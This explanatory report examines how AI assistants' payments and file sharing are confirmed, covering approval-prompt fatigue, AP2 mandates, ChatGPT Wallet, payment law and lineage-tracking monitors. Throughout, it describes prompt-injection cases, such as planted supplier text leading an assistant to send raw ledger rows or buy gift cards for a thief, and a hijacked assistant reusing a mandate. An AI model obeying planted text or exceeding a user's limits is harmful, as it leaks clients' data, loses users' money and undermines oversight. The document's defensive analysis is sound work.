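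The case for training is weaker, because knowing about the risk in general didn't make participants in the study by Li and colleagues check. They rated a medical task as the most dangerous, with a severity of 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Participants who were confident that they could spot problems did no better than those who were not.

Li and colleagues think that practice with simulated attacks would work better. Over 90% of the people who saw reminders or alerts and noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, but this is only a stated intention from the people who needed training least. A company could run such exercises for its staff, but the studio owner works for herself and is unlikely to simulate an attack on her own mailbox.

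### When friction protects and when people remove it

Li and colleagues argue that some friction is worth keeping. People who saw interrupting alerts noticed more attacks than people who saw a disclaimer, and they still rated the system as pleasant. But within the alert group, those who missed the attack gave higher ratings (4.59 on average) than those who noticed it (3.96). High pleasantness ratings are therefore a poor sign that friction is working, since some users may enjoy feeling protected even when they miss the attack.

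How people treat different kinds of action better supports adding friction. Most developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they look harder at deletions and unexpected requests, and 22.4% refused blanket permissions because they wanted to decide each time. But people who want to be asked may not answer carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which Salerno and colleagues cite, people who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask" and then approved most of the overreach themselves.

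One argument against frequent approval prompts is that people find ways to avoid them. Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode describes two. Users can run the assistant in a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to set up, or switch the prompts off, which is easy but usually unsafe. According to Anthropic's figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

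Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval was part of the cause in 80 of their 290 reports (28%). They attribute its use to the hundreds of prompts that a single session can produce. The 28% figure doesn't show that automatic approval raises the risk, because showing that would require knowing how much of all assistant work runs without prompts. If that share were close to Anthropic's 25%, automatic approval would be about as common in the reports as in ordinary use. This comparison is only suggestive, because the reports cover 13 products and include weaknesses that harmed nobody.

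Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that frequent prompts keep people safe.

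Approval prompts seem most defensible when they are rare, concern something the user can check in a few seconds, and come before an action she can't undo. A prompt before a payment to a new account meets these conditions if the gateway has already done the comparison for her. Prompting her before the assistant opens each file meets none of them and gives her a reason to look for the setting that turns off all prompts. The gateway should therefore let her silence routine prompts for an afternoon or for one job without silencing those about payments to new accounts.

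## Confirming payments

The printer's invoice must be paid by bank transfer, so one bank can examine the payment, ask the studio owner about it and carry it out. A card purchase splits this work among the shop, its payment processor, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the bank that issued the card. When an assistant makes the purchase, all four need evidence that the owner wanted it, although she may not have dealt with any of them directly.

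### One purchase from request to settlement

Suppose she asks the assistant to buy a toner cartridge, and it finds one for €84. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025, sets out how the purchase can proceed. The steps below follow AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for a user who is available to approve:

1. Card: the owner has already registered her card with a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The assistant never receives the card number.
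2. Basket: the assistant chooses the cartridge. The shop signs the basket, which commits it to supplying those goods at that price.
3. Approval: a trusted surface, which is AP2's name for a trusted display, shows her the basket and the card. She approves with a fingerprint or another check, and this produces two signed records called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment.
4. Token: the assistant sends the payment mandate to the wallet. The wallet checks it and returns a payment token, a substitute card number that the card network issues.
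5. Order: the assistant gives the shop the token and the mandate for the goods. The shop checks that the mandate matches the basket it signed.
6. Authorisation: the processor checks that the token is valid for this basket and sends the payment through the network to the card's issuer. The issuer approves it, declines it or asks the owner for another check, for example in her banking app.
7. Receipts: the shop and the processor return signed receipts for the order and the payment.
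8. Settlement: the issuer pays the shop's bank through the network, usually within a few days, and the charge appears on her statement.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who holds the real card number? | The wallet and the card's issuer |
| Who issues the token? | The card network |
| Who asks the owner? | The trusted surface, and sometimes the issuer as well |
| Who can produce the proof later? | The assistant and the shop for the goods; the assistant, wallet, network and processor for the payment |

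A thief who breaks into the shop's records finds the substitute number, not the real one. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, written for a different checkout standard called the Agentic Commerce Protocol, also limits each token to a single use, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. In that design, the shop's payment processor or a credential vault issues the token. None of this prevents the purchase of a cartridge that doesn't fit her printer, because the token is valid for that purchase too.

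### What the mandates contain

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money and goes to the wallet, the processor and sometimes the network. Either mandate can be closed, authorising one finished purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the assistant has yet to find. Older articles describe Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. According to FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 payments, those names come from publicity for version 0.1, and version 0.2 works differently.

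| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Conditions on what the assistant may buy, and the assistant's public key | The user |
| Closed Checkout | A hash of the basket that the shop signed | The user, or the assistant under an open mandate |
| Open Payment | Conditions such as a budget and which cards to use, and the assistant's public key | The user |
| Closed Payment | The amount, and a hash of the same basket | The user, or the assistant under an open mandate |

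The shared hash is a form of action binding, so the €84 payment should fail if the assistant tries to use it for a different basket.

The hash also hides the shopping list from the wallet and the network, which don't need it. But identical baskets could produce the same hash, so someone with a list of common baskets could work out what she had bought. AP2 prevents this by requiring the shop to use a kind of signature that includes a random value, so the same basket has a different hash each time.

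### Approving the basket or approving limits

In the toner purchase, the owner saw the final basket. AP2 calls this the direct, or "human present", mode. The shop and the wallet check her signature on the closed mandates.

In the autonomous mode, the user approves limits in advance and is not present for the purchase. The documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000 as soon as they go on sale. The assistant must first repeat back its interpretation of her request, which she confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. When the tickets go on sale, the assistant signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with her open mandates. The shop checks the goods against her conditions, and the wallet checks the payment. If her request is too vague for the shop to be sure what she wants, the shop can require her to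 come back and confirm.

A signature in the direct mode is evidence that the user approved that specific purchase. In the autonomous mode, it shows only that the assistant believed the purchase was within limits the user had approved. For example, if the user approved buying tickets near the main stage, the assistant might buy ones that are near it but behind a pillar.

### What AP2 leaves to trust

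AP2 treats the assistant as "a potential attacker", so it bars language models from running the trusted surface and requires ordinary code to check every mandate. For the same reason, it recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

One of its rules is harder to reconcile with that assumption. After presenting an open mandate, the assistant must not present another until it has received a rejection for the first. This is meant to stop an assistant from using one permission for several purchases, but a hijacked assistant could ignore the rule. It could present the concert mandate to two ticket sellers at once, and each would see a valid mandate and a price under $1,000. To prevent the second purchase, the wallet or the network has to record the mandate's first use.

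The shop has a conflict of interest because it checks whether the goods meet the owner's conditions and also profits from the sale. A dishonest shop could accept an order that breaks those conditions, and the wallet might not detect it because it receives the conditions on payment but not those on goods. The owner could prove the breach afterwards by comparing the basket with her open Checkout Mandate, if someone had kept both. AP2 leaves it to others to set rules for keeping and retrieving them.

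The user's signature may also be weaker evidence of approval than it seems. A shop or wallet can accept either the user's own credential or a signature from an assistant provider on its trusted list. If it accepts the provider's signature, it relies on the provider's word that the user approved the payment.

A mandate also cannot correct the assistant's choice of goods. If a seller plants text in a product listing that steers the assistant towards an overpriced cartridge, every hash will still match, as with the altered invoice. The owner can notice that €84 is too much in the direct mode, but in the autonomous mode the purchase goes through if the price is within her limit.

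### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google to work with AP2, also addresses how to show what the user asked for. Users authorise and control what an assistant does, and the framework creates what Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, calls "a shared record of user intent" for everyone involved in the payment. This record would help when a shop and a bank disagree, but it can only contain what the user expressed, so if she asked for "toner", it won't show which printer she meant.

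On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google and Mastercard had contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to its standards work. Its Payments Technical Working Group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, is using both as a starting point for specifications on purchases by assistants. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, chaired at launch by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on the broader problem of how users can safely delegate actions to assistants.

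The companies that sell assistants and payment services therefore lead the work, and none of the named chairs represents consumers. This may speed up adoption because these companies have to build the result, but they also have an interest in who is held responsible. Neither contribution is a finished FIDO standard, and FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says the groups will evaluate and develop them further.

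### An advance permission in numbers

Suppose the studio owner tires of approving office supplies. She lets the assistant buy from stationery shops for 30 days, at up to €100 an item and €300 a month.

| What the assistant tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| A €90 train ticket | Blocked: wrong kind of shop |
| A €140 desk lamp from a stationery shop | Blocked: over the item limit |
| A fourth item at €100 | Blocked: the total would be €400 |
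| Paper on day 31 | Blocked: the permission has expired |
| Twelve €25 cartridges that don't fit her printer | Allowed: €300 |
| A €95 chair that another shop sells for €60 | Allowed |
| Three €100 gift cards, with the codes sent to a thief | Allowed, if the rule looks only at the kind of shop |

The permission stops purchases that look suspicious, but not bad purchases of an ordinary type and amount. Gift cards are the worst case because a thief can spend the code within minutes, whereas the user can return a purchase such as a chair. Card networks classify shops, not individual products, so a rule against gift cards has to check the contents of the basket.

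The largest loss looks like €300, but it depends on how the system counts:

| How the limit works | Largest total |
|---|---|
| One count for the full 30 days | €300 |
| A new allowance each calendar month, with the permission running from 16 November to 15 December | €600 |
| One count, but two €300 orders arrive together and the system checks both before recording either | €600 |
| Each shop keeps its own count | €300 at every shop, up to the card's own limit |
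| One count, but the assistant may take out subscriptions | €300 in the first 30 days, plus later instalments |

Three subscriptions at €100 a month, each with a 12-month minimum term, would fit the limit in the first month but commit her to €3,600 over the year. Delivery charges can also push the total over the limit if it covers only the price of the goods. Like any cumulative limit, this one needs a single running total, which the wallet or the issuing bank can keep. The safest version also sets aside the money before each order is placed, includes all charges, and bars subscriptions and gift cards. Some legitimate orders will then fail, such as a subscription for cheaper ink.

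Advance permission may not save her much. At the 20 seconds per request and €30 an hour assumed earlier, approving three purchases takes a minute and costs €0.50. If she would catch 60% of bad purchases, being asked is worth €0.50 when the chance of losing the full €300 in a month is above about 1 in 360. Advance permission makes more sense when she buys many small items or when, as with the concert tickets, she may not be available at the right moment.

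AP2's autonomous mode is not well suited to a monthly allowance, because its rule for presenting open mandates assumes one successful purchase per mandate. Developers can define new kinds of conditions, but enforcing a monthly total also requires someone to track spending across shops.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works with dots, the company's personal agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase.

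A ChatGPT Wallet user adds a card once. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*, she can review the merchant, items, total, card, and any shipping or recurring-payment terms before each purchase. Showing the recurring terms is a good choice because a small first payment can hide a long commitment. She approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, and the card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* adds that each approval creates a record of what she authorised, and that banks and networks still evaluate the transaction as they would any other.

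Approving the payment doesn't guarantee that the shop has accepted the order. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that OpenAI advises users to check the retailer's confirmation. An assistant that sees no confirmation might try again, so a user who is asked to approve a second payment for the same goods should first check whether the original order went through.

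OpenAI supplies both the assistant and the wallet. AP2 would allow this as long as no language model controls the approval screen. The user then relies on one company to keep the assistant and the wallet separate, whereas an approval request from her bank's own app would come from a company that did not build the assistant.

For now, the wallet is open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who are at least 18 and have an eligible US card. OpenAI wants to learn from real purchases before expanding it, so evidence on fraud and mistaken orders is not yet available. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to give advance permission for ChatGPT to handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Visa and OpenAI had described similar controls in June. Axios' *Visa plugs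 OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that users could also restrict merchants under that plan, and that the system might eventually pay business invoices such as the printer's.

### Visa's payment passkeys

A payment passkey lets cardholders approve an online payment with their phone's lock instead of a password or a code sent by text. Biometric Update's *Visa expands payment passkeys, from issuer rollout to AI agent commerce* says that Visa has launched the service with IDFC FIRST Bank in India, where text-message codes are still common. Cardholders there can use a fingerprint, their face, or the phone's PIN, password or pattern.

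In Germany, Visa, the bank ING and the payment company Worldline completed a live purchase with an AI agent. A consumer specified what to buy and when, and a merchant's agent found a product that met those conditions. The consumer then confirmed the purchase with a payment passkey and a biometric check, and ING authorised the payment. The companies present this as evidence that such purchases can work under existing European rules.

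This transaction is good evidence for purchases that a person confirms. But it is a single transaction by willing partners, so it doesn't show how often the process fails. The consumer also authenticated the purchase, so it doesn't test whether an assistant may pay later under an advance permission.

### Banks and shops that refuse assistants

Other companies restrict assistants. Constantin reports that the brokerage Schwab and the bank JPMorgan are blocking AI agents, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. JPMorgan's Chase cards still work in ChatGPT Wallet if the user is the primary account holder. These policies are compatible because a bank can decline a single payment made with a token, whereas letting an assistant log in exposes the whole account.

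Some shops block assistants by accident because they have trained their defences for years to stop automated checkout, and fraud systems may reject a purchase that the user has approved. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes OpenAI's advice to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from automated software. With this method, a shop can tell which company's agent is visiting but not whether someone has hijacked it, so the shop still has a reason to look for unusual orders.

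### Later payments under European law

European rules require strong customer authentication for most online payments that the customer initiates. She has to provide at least two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is. A passkey on her phone can provide two of them, the phone and her fingerprint.

Dynamic linking adds the requirement that her approval covers a specific amount and payee. When the owner grants the stationery permission on 16 November, the assistant hasn't yet chosen a shop or a price. Her approval that day can't meet the requirement for a purchase on 3 December. The later payment needs a new check unless one of these routes applies:

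| Route | Condition | Does it fit the stationery permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee each time | No, because the purchases vary |
| Trusted payee | The customer has put the shop on a list held by her bank | Only for shops on the list |
| Small payments | Up to €30 each, with no more than €100 in total or five payments since the last full check | Only for cheap items |
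| Low-risk payments | Up to €500, depending on fraud rates | Possibly, if the bank considers the purchase low-risk |
| Payments the shop initiates | The customer authenticated when she agreed to the later charges | Only if the shop, and not the assistant, initiates the payment |

The first four routes are optional, so a bank can still demand a fingerprint for every purchase. The last route covers arrangements such as a hotel charging a stored card after checkout. It seems the most useful for advance permissions because the amount can vary, but it is an awkward fit for an assistant. The assistant acts for the customer, so a bank could reasonably treat its order as a payment she initiated. The case for this route would be stronger if the companies arranged for the shop to charge her card under an agreement she had signed. However, each shop would then need such an agreement, which would remove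 much of the benefit of letting an assistant shop around.

European law also gives customers some protection after payment. If a customer did not authorise a payment, her bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. If the bank skipped strong authentication, she bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. Banks therefore take on risk when they use the exemptions to make advance permissions convenient. For authorised payments that a shop initiates, she can claim a refund within eight weeks if she had not agreed an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. This right might help with a €300 toner order, but not with a normally priced cartridge of the wrong type.

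### Whether an assistant's mistake is authorised in the United States

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Neither mentions AI assistants, so how they apply to an assistant's payments depends on rules written for people.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But if the consumer has given someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised to make them. Under the official commentary, this applies even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. For example, a consumer who lends someone a debit card for groceries is liable if the borrower also buys a television.

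A bank could argue that an assistant is in the borrower's position. The consumer could reply that software is not a person under the regulation, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. That reply may fail because the company that operates the assistant is an organisation. She has a better argument if she approved a token for one purchase, because she never gave the assistant general access to her account.

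Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The bill came to about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the limit on liability did not apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card. A spending limit that a user gives only to an AI assistant might also fail to protect the user. A limit recorded with both the wallet and the bank would offer more protection, because the bank could not easily claim that a payment over the limit appeared to be authorised.

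A consumer who gives an assistant access to an account probably authorises many of the payments it makes by mistake, especially when the access is broad and the assistant misjudges what she wants. It is less clear whether a payment caused by prompt injection is authorised. Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery, but a thief who plants instructions in a web page never obtains it, because the assistant keeps the token and makes the payment for him. The consumer can argue that she gave the thief no authority, while the bank can argue that the payment came from software she had chosen and connected. The consumer's argument seems fairer, but the commentary's wording could support either.

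Regulation E also applies only to accounts held mainly for personal purposes. A design studio in the United States that paid from a business account could not rely on it and would depend more on its contract with the bank.

### Who should bear the loss

The consumer's position is strongest when she never saw the purchase. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, argues that the usual chain of responsibility breaks when a user has linked a card but has not approved or evaluated the specific item. That argument is much weaker if the wallet asks the user to approve every purchase, because the bank can point to a screen showing the goods and total, and to the fingerprint that followed.

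Merchants can answer that they delivered what a valid order requested, but they still carry much of the practical burden. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its payment processor handle refunds and chargebacks (disputed payments that the card issuer takes back from the merchant). A merchant that accepts an assistant's order therefore risks losing both the goods and the money, but declining every doubtful order means losing sales. Signed mandates would help merchants show that an order was within the user's conditions.

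Card networks want to keep their existing rules. In Fortune (2026), Visa's Jack Forestell says the company will ask whether the consumer really intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He says the case may be different if both did their part but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases. These changes are sensible, but they leave open who pays if the assistant, which acts between the consumer and the merchant, still causes an error.

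The assistant's operator may try to pass the loss to the user. According to ConductAtlas's summary, an update to OpenAI's service terms requires people who use dots to give these agents clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor their actions, and makes users liable for the agents' transactions. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate terms for ChatGPT Wallet, which may add to or change these rules. A contract with OpenAI can't remove a consumer's legal rights against her bank, but if the bank rightly treats a payment as authorised, she may have nobody else to claim from.

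AP2's records would make some disputes easier to settle than others. The last column of the table below is a judgement, because AP2 leaves liability to the payment networks and the law.

| What went wrong | What the records would show | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charges €184 for the €84 basket | The charge differs from the signed amount | The shop |
| The assistant buys an item outside the user's limits, and the shop accepts it | The basket breaks a condition the shop had to check | The shop |
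| The wallet issues a token above the agreed budget | The amount breaks a condition the wallet had to check | The wallet provider or the issuing bank |
| The assistant buys the wrong cartridge within the limits | Everything matches | The user, unless the shop accepts a return |
| Planted text makes the assistant buy gift cards within the limits | Everything matches | Unclear |

Making the user pay for the wrong cartridge gives her a reason to set careful limits. Making her pay for the gift cards is harder to justify, because the operator, unlike her, can make the assistant more resistant to planted text. Banks might object that if operators covered every such loss, a dishonest user could order gift cards, spend them and blame planted text. To check the user's claim, an investigator would need the web page the assistant had read, which neither mandate contains.

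## Confirming document sharing

A mistaken payment involves a known sum, but nobody can put a figure on the harm if the studio's assistant sends the accountant the whole ledger instead of the summary totals. The harm depends on who reads the file, what they do with it and how much it matters to the clients it names. A gateway can require confirmation for payments above €250, but there is no comparable number for a file. File size is a poor substitute, because one page of unpaid client bills can do more damage than a thousand product photos.

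A bank can refund a payment, but someone who has copied a shared file keeps the copy whatever the owner does afterwards. A sharing request is also harder to check than a payment request. An amount and an account number describe nearly everything a payment will do, but a file name and a recipient don't show what the assistant put in the file several steps earlier.

### What a sharing prompt has to show

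Google Drive stores each grant of access as a permission, a record of who may do what with a file or folder. The fields in Google's *REST Resource*, the reference page for these records, and the rules in Google's guide to sharing are a good basis for a prompt:

| The prompt should show | Why it matters | Example for the studio |
|---|---|---|
| The file or folder | A folder can hold far more than its name suggests | The folder "Accounts 2026" |
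| What comes with it | Everything in a folder inherits the folder's permissions | 43 files, including the client ledger |
| The recipient | Access can go to one person, a group, everyone at a company, or anyone at all | The accountant's full address |
| The rights | The recipient may be able to view, comment or edit, and editors can often share the file further | View only |
| The end date | Without one, access lasts until someone removes it | 31 December |

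Files added to a shared folder later also inherit its permissions. If the assistant saves a copy of the ledger in a folder that the printer can already open, the printer can read the ledger even though the assistant never asked to share it. The gateway therefore has to treat saving or moving a file into a shared folder as sharing.

A gateway can also accidentally omit the most important detail, the recipient's identity. Unless the gateway requests more fields, Drive returns only a permission's kind, identifier, recipient type and role. A prompt built from that response could show the owner that "one person" will be able to view the file, but not who that person is.

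An email attachment has no access rights or end date, so the prompt should instead show that the accountant will receive a copy the owner can't withdraw.

### One file or the whole drive

The assistant's token determines which files it can reach before any prompt appears. Google's documentation sets out the main choices:

| Scope | What the app can do | Google's classification |
|---|---|---|
| `drive.file` | See, change, create and delete only those files that the user uses with the app | Non-sensitive, recommended |
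| `drive.readonly` | See and download every file | Restricted |
| `drive` | See, change, create and delete every file | Restricted |

Developers who request a restricted scope face a stricter review, which includes a security assessment if their servers store or transmit the data. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request a restricted scope if their app only uploads, downloads or deletes specific files.

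An assistant has more reason to need broad access because it often has to search for the right file. Google's *Configure the Drive MCP server* describes a connection for assistants such as Claude. Google opened this connection to developers as a public preview on 1 May 2026. It uses `drive.readonly` and `drive.file` together, so the assistant can read the whole drive but change only the files it works with. This protects the ledger from deletion, but the assistant can still read it under `drive.readonly` and copy its rows into a new file under `drive.file`.

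The server's list of tools includes one for reading a file's permissions but none for granting them. Others could still receive the new file by email or through a shared folder. Google requires the user's approval before sensitive actions, including sending email and sharing or trashing files, and asks for it through MCP's forms. The application that runs the assistant displays those forms, so they aren't a separate channel. Google also advises users to set the application's own confirmation prompts to "Always allow" to avoid duplicates. That should reduce fatigue, but it leaves a single form as the only human check.

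Narrower permissions are possible in principle. *Out-of-Band, Just-in-time Auth for MCP* (Dissanayaka, 2026) shows a phone prompt that lets an assistant read one named spreadsheet for 15 minutes, using a scope that includes the file's name. Google's table has no scope like that, so a gateway would have to hold a broader token and enforce the limit itself. Even then, permission to read a workbook covers all its sheets, including the ones the accountant shouldn't see.

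### When every field is acceptable

The studio owner has told the assistant to send the accountant only the summary totals. While collecting the figures, the assistant reads a supplier's message with planted text saying that accountants need every line. It copies the raw invoice rows, client names included, into a new file called report.csv and asks to send it. The gateway's prompt contains nothing suspicious:

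| Field | What the owner sees | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| File | report.csv | Yes, she is expecting a report |
| Recipient | The accountant's usual address | Yes, she named the accountant herself |
| Rights | A copy of one file | Yes |
| Action | Send email | Yes, she asked for it |

If she approves, the accountant gets the raw rows. A trusted display doesn't prevent this, because the file name and address are accurate, and action binding only guarantees that the accountant receives this exact file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which uses a similar example with an auditor, calls this a cumulative authorization failure, in which each step passes its own check but the steps together do what the user prohibited.

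Such leaks can happen without an attack. *AgentRaft* (2026) traces them to the ordinary way assistants work, in which each tool's output feeds the next and private data can travel further than the user intended. The owner could check a short report.csv by opening it on her phone, but in a long file she might miss client names in column R.

### Tracking where a file came from

Lineage tracking is a record of the sources that went into each file. Software outside the assistant keeps the record by watching tool calls, so it doesn't depend on the assistant's description of its own work. When the assistant reads sources z1 to zk and then writes a new file z′, the rule is:

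```
L(z′) ⊇ L(z1) ∪ L(z2) ∪ … ∪ L(zk)
```

Here L(z) is the set of everything z descends from, so the new file inherits at least the full ancestry of each source. Report.csv descends from the ledger and the supplier's message. If the assistant renames it or copies it into a third file, the result keeps that ancestry, and the restriction on the ledger still applies to it.

*SPA* (2026) applies a similar rule to both secrecy and trust. An output takes the secrecy level of its most secret input and the trust level of its least trusted input, so a model's summary of a thief's email remains untrusted. *SPA* also takes into account the circumstances in which a step runs. For example, if the assistant sends one reminder for each overdue client, the number of reminders reveals something about the ledger even if no reminder quotes it.

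Before an action runs, a monitor compares the file's history with the user's instruction and gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The history is complete and the result fits the instruction | A file of totals that a known program calculated |
| Violation | The history is complete and the result breaks the instruction | Report.csv, with its raw invoice rows |
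| Unknown | Part of the history is missing | A file that an outside website converted |

The third verdict prevents the monitor from treating missing evidence as proof of safety or of an attack.

### Why careful tracking raises false alarms

Applied strictly, the inheritance rule would also block the file the owner asked for, because the totals come from the same restricted rows. The monitor therefore has to check how the data was processed as well as where it came from. Ordinary code that adds up a column and outputs one number can safely lower the result's sensitivity, a step called declassification. Asking a language model to summarise the ledger is riskier, since it might repeat a client's name.

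The rule also treats everything the assistant has read as something it used, because the tracker can't easily detect what influenced the model's words. If the assistant opens the ledger and then writes a thank-you note to the printer, the note inherits the ledger's restriction even if it contains only two polite sentences. Over a long job, more and more harmless material becomes restricted, a problem called label creep.

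In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of assistants, without running any language models. They counted the tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after exposure to it. In one test with five assistants and 20 calls, 4 of which introduced sensitive data, the share of calls counted was about 5 percentage points lower when the assistants communicated directly than when they sent messages through a central coordinator. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few assistants also helped. The studio could use one assistant for the ledger and another for letters. But Gregory and colleagues found that no arrangement eliminated label creep, so some form of declassification is still necessary.

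More precise tracking reduces false alarms but can miss real leaks. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and keeps only their labels. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the label creep but had misses in 3.9% of test episodes. That may be fine for the studio's price lists, but a leak in about one of every 25 episodes would be hard to accept for the ledger.

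Cruder tracking can raise more false alarms and miss more real flows. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real flows across 400 scenarios, while NeuroTaint, which also analyzes meaning, raised 16 and missed 13. FIDES treated a path from a source to a destination as strong evidence that data had moved along it. It missed cases in which the assistant rewrote the data or used it in a later session, such as when it reads the ledger on Monday and recalls a client's debt on Wednesday.

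The size of the labelled unit also matters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, because a model processes text from many sources as one stream. If the studio's tracker labelled each sheet instead of the whole workbook, and the gateway gave the assistant only the totals sheet, the assistant would never receive the client list.

Microsoft already sells a simple form of lineage tracking to organisations. According to Microsoft, when its Copilot assistant creates content from several labelled files, it applies the highest-priority label among them. The inherited label can replace a lower-priority label that a person chose. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports that, according to release notes from 1 July, users get a notice if Copilot can't label a generated file before they share or store it.

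Microsoft also documents several gaps, including that chat messages don't inherit their team's label and that Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels on data from outside sources. Labels are also less specific than instructions. A "Confidential" label might correctly allow the accountant to receive financial files, but it would then let report.csv through too, because it doesn't record that the user wanted to send only the totals.

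### Four approval screens compared

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested whether a better confirmation screen helps people catch requests that break the user's instructions. Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media took part, 20 for each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions about email, cloud documents or purchasing, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the instructions, some in ways that only the earlier steps revealed.

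The conventional screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every step. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, arranged the third screen's facts around the result. It quoted the instruction at the top and stated the combined effect of the steps just above the buttons, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It linked this statement to the steps that supported it and left the person to judge whether the effect broke the instruction.

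| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% (108 of 120) | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% (105 of 120) | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% (103 of 120) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. After adjustment for the type and length of task, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consent ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The analysis was exploratory and not preregistered. The time saving over the log is only slightly more certain, at about 5 seconds with an interval from 0.1 to 11.

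People also answered more comprehension questions correctly with the consent ledger (81.7%) and the log (76.7%) than with the short description (57.1%). But the two fuller screens were much more tiring, with workload scores of 43.0 and 44.3, compared with 27.3 for the short description.

The consent ledger didn't help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may not be enough to explain that raw rows went into a draft, the draft into a table and the table into the attachment. The researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation, but they haven't tested either.

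Half the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas the studio owner might see one unsafe request in a hundred. She would probably get used to approving requests and so approve a higher proportion of the unsafe ones than the volunteers did. Wrong refusals would also disrupt her work far more often, since nearly all her requests would be legitimate.

### The monitor as a gate

The volunteers saw correct statements about each file's history. In real use, a monitor has to produce those statements, and the owner won't see any consequence the monitor misses. The researchers tested their monitor at 120 points where an assistant was about to break an instruction. It raised an alert at 107 of them (89.2%), answered "unknown" at six and missed seven. At 120 matching harmless points, it raised five false alerts and answered "unknown" twice. All 240 points came from scripted variations on 24 pairs of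 scenarios, so the figures are less certain than if the tests had been independent.

The team also used the monitor as an execution gate, which blocks violations and unknowns without asking anyone. In 120 runs with malicious content, an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B carried out an unauthorised action in 52 without the gate (43.3%) and in 6 with it (5.0%). The assistant completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the gate, down from 104 without it. Results with Qwen3-8B were similar, at 58 unauthorised actions without the gate and 7 with it. Both models are small and old, and a newer assistant would probably attempt fewer such actions.

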